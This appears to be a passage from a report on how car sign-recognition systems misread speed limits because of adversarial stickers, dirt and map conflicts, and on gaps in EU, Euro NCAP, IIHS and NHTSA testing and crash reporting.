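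A certificate covers only stickers within its size limit. The basic certificate allows for one square patch, whereas RP2's attack used several stickers. PatchCleanser can allow for two patches, but in a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, it certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. These certificates apply only to the classifier, so they don't help if a sticker stops the detector from finding the sign.

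The proof also applies to mud, because it doesn't depend on what caused the change. It covers a single spot of mud on the sign if the spot fits within the size limit, but it doesn't cover scattered splashes. Mud on the lens will usually exceed the limit, because its blurred shadow can be wider than the whole sign.

### Checks across frames and networks

A car can wait for several frames to agree before it accepts a sign, which is useful against very brief false signs. Suppose that the car classifies every third frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second, and needs three matching results. A phantom stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds appears in about four frames and gives at most two results, so the car ignores it. One shown for 400 milliseconds gives four results, so the car accepts it. Waiting for the third result takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres.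 This check matters more in cars that keep signs in memory for a long time.

Using several different networks might catch a misreading that repeats in every frame. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines the answers of three networks and tests the combination on pictures of signs altered by adversarial attacks. If each network made independent errors on 5% of pictures, two or more would be wrong on only 0.7%. But an adversarial example that fools one network often fools others, and an informed attacker can optimise one sticker to fool all three. Voting also can't restore a digit covered by mud, or a sign that dirt on the lens hides from every network.

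### When the map and the camera disagree

A map is a more independent check, because a sticker or mud on the sign can't change it. The table shows three ways the map could list a limit of 50 km/h while the camera reads 80 around temporary roadworks.

| Situation | True limit | Trust the map | Trust the camera | Use the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud makes the 3 on a temporary 30 sign look like an 8 | 30 | 50, too fast | 80, too fast | 50, too fast |
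| The roadworks have ended and the limit is 80 again, but the map still lists the temporary 50 | 80 | 50, too slow | 80, correct | 50, too slow |
| The temporary limit is 50, but the crew forgot to cover the usual 80 sign | 50 | 50, correct | 80, too fast | 50, correct |

In the muddy-sign case, the camera and the map are both wrong, and the camera's error is worse. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 28 metres from 50 and 58 metres from 80. Under the EU preamble's preference for a real sign over the map, the car would show 80 in all three cases.

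Any rule that uses only the two numbers must fail in at least two of these cases, because the numbers are the same in every case but the true limit is different in each. The car needs more evidence, such as cones and barriers, the age of the map entry, the speed of other traffic, or the next speed-limit sign. Until then, a driver-assistance system could show the lower number with a question mark and leave the decision to the driver. A driverless car has to choose a speed itself, and slowing down gives it more time to find another sign.

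Plausibility rules use general knowledge about roads instead of a map entry. A car could reject a limit that doesn't exist in that country, or one that is too high for the type of road. A rule like this could have stopped the Teslas in the McAfee test from accepting 85 mph. It wouldn't help if a sticker or mud made the car read a 50 sign as 60, since both are ordinary limits.

The rules also have to accept sudden drops in the speed limit, because roadworks often cause them. An attacker could exploit this with a false low limit, like the 5 km/h signs that Ma and colleagues made production cars display. Rejecting every very low limit would stop that attack, but the car would then ignore real ones too.

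If mud on the lens hides a sign completely, a plausibility rule has no reading to check, and the car has only the map to rely on, which may not list temporary signs. Few public tests seem to measure how well map checks and plausibility rules handle altered or dirty signs, so there is little basis for estimating how many errors they prevent.

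## What road tests and official rules measure

Production cars often show the wrong speed limit on ordinary roads, even when nobody has tampered with the signs. The measured error rate depends on what testers count. One recent car was right for 91% of the distance it drove but wrong at about a quarter of the places where the limit changed. The official tests leave out most of the mud, snow and glare that make signs hard to read, so a good score is weak evidence that a car can read signs in those conditions.

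### The EU approval test

Before a speed-assistance system can be sold in the EU, a technical service (an organisation that tests vehicles for national authorities) must check it. One test in the European Commission's regulation uses signs that aren't in the car's map. The technical service puts up at least three different speed limit signs of its choice, and the car must show every limit correctly. This is meant to ensure that the system can detect temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

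Testing three signs is enough to expose a system that relies entirely on its map, but not one that makes occasional mistakes. A car that misread one sign in ten at random would still have a 73% chance of reading all three correctly (0.9³). For the other numerical signs used in the EU, the manufacturer can show compliance with documents.

The longer test is a 400-kilometre drive on public roads. It uses this score:

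score = distance with the correct limit ÷ total distance counted

The car must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three kinds of road: urban, non-urban, and motorways or similar roads. Each kind must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be driven in darkness. The car may use its map on this drive, so the score measures the camera and map together. A car whose camera misses many permanent signs could still pass if its map is good.

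Both tests count a sign only if it is in clear view for at least one second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. They exclude signs with significant fading, bending, cracking or vandalism, and signs even partly covered by leaves, snow or dirt.

Suppose dirty or overgrown signs set the limit for 20 of the 400 kilometres, and the car shows the wrong limit for all 20 and the correct one everywhere else. The driver would see the correct limit for 95% of the distance. The official score would be 100%, because the formula appears to leave those 20 kilometres out of both the total distance and the distance with the correct limit.

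Some of these exclusions make sense, because nobody can reproduce the same splash of mud for every car, and no camera can read a number under thick snow. But the rules exclude a sign with one dirty corner as well as one completely covered by snow. Outside the test conditions, the regulation imposes only a general duty to "avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions" and sets no numerical limit. An adversarial sticker would probably count as vandalism, so a car can get approval without being able to read a sign that has one.

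The manufacturer must ensure the system stays this reliable for 14 years after it builds the car, but has to provide free map updates for only seven. After that, an owner who doesn't pay for updates may depend more and more on the camera.

The thresholds have stayed the same since the regulation took effect. A 2023 amendment only corrected certain language versions, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, and the Commission sent the Council another correction in November 2025 (European Commission's *Berichtigung der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) 2021/1958 der Kommission* (2025)).

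In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a new category for small electric cars and planned to freeze their safety standards for ten years. If the EU adopted a stricter sign-reading test during such a freeze, these cars might not have to pass it. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, opposes any weakening of the existing rules (ETSC (2026)).

### Counting changes instead of kilometres

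A score based on distance gives little weight to short stretches of road. A 10-kilometre road might have a limit of 80 km/h, except in two 400-metre school zones where the limit is 30. A car that misses both 30 signs would show 80 the whole way. It would be right for 9.2 of the 10 kilometres, or 92%, but wrong in both school zones, where children are most likely to cross. The limit changes four times, and the car would show the right number after only two of those changes.

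Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, used both ways of counting in a trial it published in June 2026. Its staff drove three cars a total of just over 4,500 miles on a wide variety of roads over more than three weeks. The table gives the results from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
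|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars scored above the EU's 90% threshold for distance. If they shared the mileage equally, the MG showed a wrong limit for about 130 miles and the BMW for about 24. The gap between the two columns suggests that many errors affected short stretches, or that the cars soon corrected them. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so normal reaction time doesn't explain the gap.

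In the trial reported by Auto Express, the MG made errors at 25% of the changes in speed limit. The article's headline says that the technology fails to read signs 25% of the time, but the trial didn't test sign reading alone, because the displayed limit came from the camera, the map or both. Some of the errors were therefore probably map errors. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani said that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was worse.

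Thatcham's error rates are much higher than the 0.49% of signs that Lazar and colleagues' pipeline missed, partly because Thatcham counted every wrong number on the display, whatever the cause. The 0.49% figure leaves out signs that the pipeline found but misread.

The BMW made fewer errors than the Tesla, but its errors could be more dangerous because they were usually much larger. When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low. Neither article gives the number of limit changes or separates the results by weather, so the reported results don't show how much rain or dirty signs contributed.

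Thatcham wants regulators to count speed-limit changes as well as distance, and Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90%, which only the BMW would have met. Drivers may also need better accuracy before they will use the system. Al-Ani said that people switch it off because of its errors.

### Impossible limits and electronic signs

All three cars sometimes showed limits that aren't legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low numbers could have come from real signs on private land, such as car parks, but that wouldn't explain 100 mph. Thatcham warned in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) that such a reading can make the car brake or accelerate sharply if the system also sets the cruise control. Al-Ani recommended filtering out any number that isn't a recognised limit in the country. This is the simplest of the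 plausibility rules from the previous section, and at least some 2026 cars evidently don't apply it strictly.

Safety experts had asked for similar checks years earlier. After a BMW got a speed limit wrong, the engineering professor Missy Cummings asked why the car hadn't compared its reading with the known limit for that road (The Ojo-Yoshida Report's *BMW Fiasco* (2023)). Phil Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed and said he expected any camera-based system to make a substantial number of errors.

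Electronic signs can also cause errors, even without dirt or an attacker. *Implications of Traffic Sign Recognition (TSR) Systems for Road Operators* (2018), a report by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road authorities, looked at how signs should change to suit cameras. A project Austroads completed that year found that cars couldn't read electronic signs consistently. A second Austroads report, *Investigating variable speed limit signs readability* (2020), set out technical criteria to make the signs easier to read.

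One likely reason is that many LED signs flash too quickly for people to notice. A camera with a short exposure can catch some of the lights while they are off, so part of a digit is missing from the picture. Better cameras haven't fully solved the problem, as LED speed limit signs still caused trouble for the Tesla in Thatcham's trial.

The Spanish motoring club RACC and its German counterpart ADAC published a joint report on traffic-sign recognition in cars, RACC's *Sistemas de reconocimiento de señales de tráfico en turismos* (2011). In a more recent paper on driver assistance, ADAC still describes misread speed limits as frequent in practice.

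### Euro NCAP's 2,000-kilometre drive

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has made its own test much longer. Until 2025, its testers used a route of only 100 kilometres, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. That was too short to reveal much. Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance "adequate" on both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, although the two cars performed very differently in Thatcham's trial.

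From 2026, testers drive each car at least 2,000 kilometres in three to five countries under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026). Lidar, radar and extra cameras on the car help to establish the true speed limit at each point. The testers calculate one score for distance and one for events. An event is usually a change in the true limit or in the displayed limit. Counting changes on the display also catches false signs. For example, if the true limit stays at 80 but the display changes to 60, that counts as an event the car got wrong.

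A car earns two points if it is right for more than 80% of the distance, and another two if it is right for enough events. The protocol writes the threshold for events as "80 -10%", which seems to mean 70%. If so, an MG with the same 74.3% as in Thatcham's trial would earn full marks for accuracy. The comparison is rough because Thatcham used different roads and defined an event slightly differently.

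Euro NCAP's 80% for distance isn't directly comparable with the EU's 90%. Euro NCAP counts all kinds of speed limit, including those that apply only in rain or at certain times. In the EU test, a system that can't take such conditions into account may assume the most common ones.

The choice of roads makes the distance score less demanding. At least 60% of the driving in each country is on highways, where limits rarely change, and at most 10% is on urban roads. A car that showed the wrong limit on every urban road could still score 90% on distance. That car would fail the EU test, which requires 80% on urban roads alone. The event score gives towns more weight because limits change more often there.

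Accuracy is also worth only 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, while a cruise control that takes its speed from the displayed limit is worth up to 8. The protocol lets the manufacturer decide whether the driver has to confirm the new speed. Without confirmation, a misread sign changes the car's speed as well as its display.

Over 2,000 kilometres of driving, a car will probably meet some rain and some dirty signs. The protocol requires at least 10% of the driving to be at night, but sets no minimum for rain, low sun or damaged signs. Euro NCAP could learn more from the same drives by publishing results for wet and dry roads separately, although one car wouldn't provide enough data. With 1,000 independent events and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If only 50 of them happened in heavy rain, the margin for those would be about 11 points. Combining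 results from many cars would reduce that margin.

In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed the new drives but argued that voluntary ratings can't replace legislation. A carmaker can still sell a car that gets a lower rating, but not one that fails the EU test. Euro NCAP also tests speed assistance in trucks, but cautions in its protocol that the test isn't meant to provide statistically significant evidence.

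### Tests in rain and with dirty windshields

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, is preparing its own rating. Its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) excludes bad visibility even more strictly than the EU rules. Staff test the cars in daylight on a straight, flat track, never in rain, snow, fog or smoke. If the car drives towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. The windshield must be clean and free of visible damage.

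In one part of the IIHS test, the car passes two speed-limit signs at least 152 metres apart, the second with a lower limit. The other parts check how the car warns a driver who is going too fast. IIHS wants to encourage systems that drivers will accept, so a controlled track makes sense. A track test can show whether a working system gives useful warnings, but not how often the system fails on real roads.

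Organisations that test cars in bad conditions have mostly measured functions other than sign recognition. In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested automatic braking and lane keeping with simulated rain and with dirty windshields. Rain made both functions noticeably worse, while dirt had little effect. The finding about dirt doesn't apply to signs, because dirt that leaves a vehicle recognisable can still hide a digit.

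In a more recent AAA test in real traffic, each car drove an average of 342 miles over 16.2 hours on highways in the daytime, according to DIGIT. The average speed was only 21 mph because AAA wanted to see how driver assistance performs in dense, slow traffic. The test did not measure sign reading or the effect of dirt. AAA also asked carmakers for clearer alerts when assistance switches itself off, which would also help when a dirty camera is the reason.

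### Which rules cover which failure

Different rules apply to a misread sign depending on its cause.

| Cause | Main rule or standard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system misreads a clean sign | EU speed-assistance regulation | Errors over up to 10% of the distance |
| Mud, snow or wear on the sign | ISO 21448 | How accurate the system has to be |
| Dirt on the camera | EU speed-assistance regulation; UN rules on automated driving | How much dirt the system has to notice |
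| An adversarial pattern on the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Whether the manufacturer has to consider it |

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. For example, a working camera can fail to read a number under snow, and a neural network can mistake a rusty 30 for an 80. Under the standard, engineers look for such situations, reduce the risk, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not cover cyberattacks. Faults in a car's electronics, such as a broken camera cable, fall under another standard, ISO 26262.

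The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage a vehicle's cybersecurity from design to the end of its life. UN Regulation 155 makes similar work a legal condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them, and test the protection.

An adversarial sticker has features of both a security problem and a safety problem. It is a security problem because someone is deliberately attacking the car. But the attacker never touches the car's electronics or sends them a message, and the camera records the sign as it should, so the sticker looks more like an unusual road condition. If a company's safety engineers treat stickers as attacks and its security engineers treat them as odd-looking signs, both teams may fail to test for them.

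These standards and Regulation 155 mainly govern how a company finds and manages risks. They don't set a pass mark for reading particular altered signs. A manufacturer could decide that stickers are a serious threat and test hundreds of them, or that the threat is too small to justify the work. Outsiders rarely see these assessments, so they can't tell how many companies have made either decision. The sign-reading tests of the EU, Euro NCAP and IIHS don't include adversarial signs.

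If the rules required tests with adversarial patterns but published a fixed set of them, carmakers could train their networks on those patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. A better test would let an independent team design patterns for each car, with a fixed amount of time and access. Wang and colleagues' tests of four production cars show that outsiders can do this without a manufacturer's help.

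The rules for automated driving deal more directly with obscured cameras. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to have ways to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The car might keep the system from switching on, slow down, or hand control back to the driver. This could help with fog or a thick film of mud, but not necessarily with a small blob that hides one sign, because the sensors can still detect distant vehicles.

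The rules on automation are changing quickly. In January 2026, a working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) endorsed new driver-assistance rules that allow features earlier versions restricted, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. By the end of June, UNECE had adopted a global framework for driverless systems. As cars do more of the driving, a person is less likely to notice a misread sign in time.

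### What crash reports leave out

Test drives can show how often cars misread signs, but not how often those mistakes cause crashes. The main US data on crashes involving automation come from reports that manufacturers must file under an order from NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. The order covers certain crashes in which an automated system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was active in the 30 seconds before the crash.

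A misread sign could easily contribute to a crash that doesn't meet this definition. A driver might crash after trusting a wrong speed limit on the display, but the display doesn't steer the car, so it doesn't count as such a system. Ordinary cruise control doesn't steer either. If McAfee's Tesla had crashed while accelerating towards 85 mph with only its cruise control on, a rule like this wouldn't have required a report.

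Even when a crash qualifies, the cause may be far behind the car. A misread speed limit can stay on the display until the next sign. At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so an investigator who looks only at the crash site wouldn't see a sign the car misread a minute earlier. By the time someone checks, the snow may have melted or the wipers may have cleaned the glass. A sticker still on the sign may look like ordinary vandalism. To identify the cause, investigators would need the camera's pictures and a record of what the software read.

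Without those records, the crash will probably count as speed-related. IIHS reports that 11,288 people died in speed-related crashes in the United States in 2024, or 29% of all road deaths. Those totals wouldn't show whether a wrong number on a display had contributed to ten of the deaths.

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about other gaps in the data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They mainly criticised Tesla's safety statistics and didn't discuss misread signs, but several of their points also apply to sign-reading errors.

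The senators object that manufacturers don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Without this information, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Researchers studying dirty cameras would also need to know how far cars drove in rain, snow and low sun. The senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, road type and operating conditions.

The order also leaves out mistakes that don't end in a crash, such as traffic violations, near misses and sudden stops. The senators mention Teslas that passed a school bus with its stop arm out. In the United States, that arm carries a stop sign, so the cars failed to obey a sign where children might be crossing, yet the crash data omits these incidents. Responses to false signs are just as hard to find in the data, because a car that brakes for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard usually doesn't hit anything.

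Much of what manufacturers report never becomes public. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. They also point out that Tesla's own statistics count a crash only if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses a limit of 30 seconds. If a driver noticed that the car was speeding, took over, and crashed ten seconds later, NHTSA would count the crash but Tesla would not.

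NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare companies. That is a fair reason to leave out mileage, since a regulator can investigate a worrying crash without knowing the crash rate. It is a weaker reason to leave out traffic violations, because a car repeatedly ignoring stop signs is an early warning of a defect even if it hasn't yet led to a crash.

EU rules require manufacturers to tell the approval authorities how much people drive with speed assistance switched off and how much they override the limit it shows. From July 2024, the authorities had to send combined figures to the European Commission at least every six months for two years. These figures don't distinguish drivers who override a wrong limit from those who ignore a correct one. The rules also restrict continuous recording of individual cases of speeding, which protects drivers' privacy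 but makes it harder to find out later whether the car misread a sign. Manufacturers could avoid much of this problem by counting how often the camera and the map disagree, without recording the location or the driver's identity.

These gaps also make it hard to tell whether adversarial signs have caused crashes. There seems to be no confirmed case, but the crash data has no category for one, and most of the evidence would be on the sign itself, which investigators may have no reason to examine.
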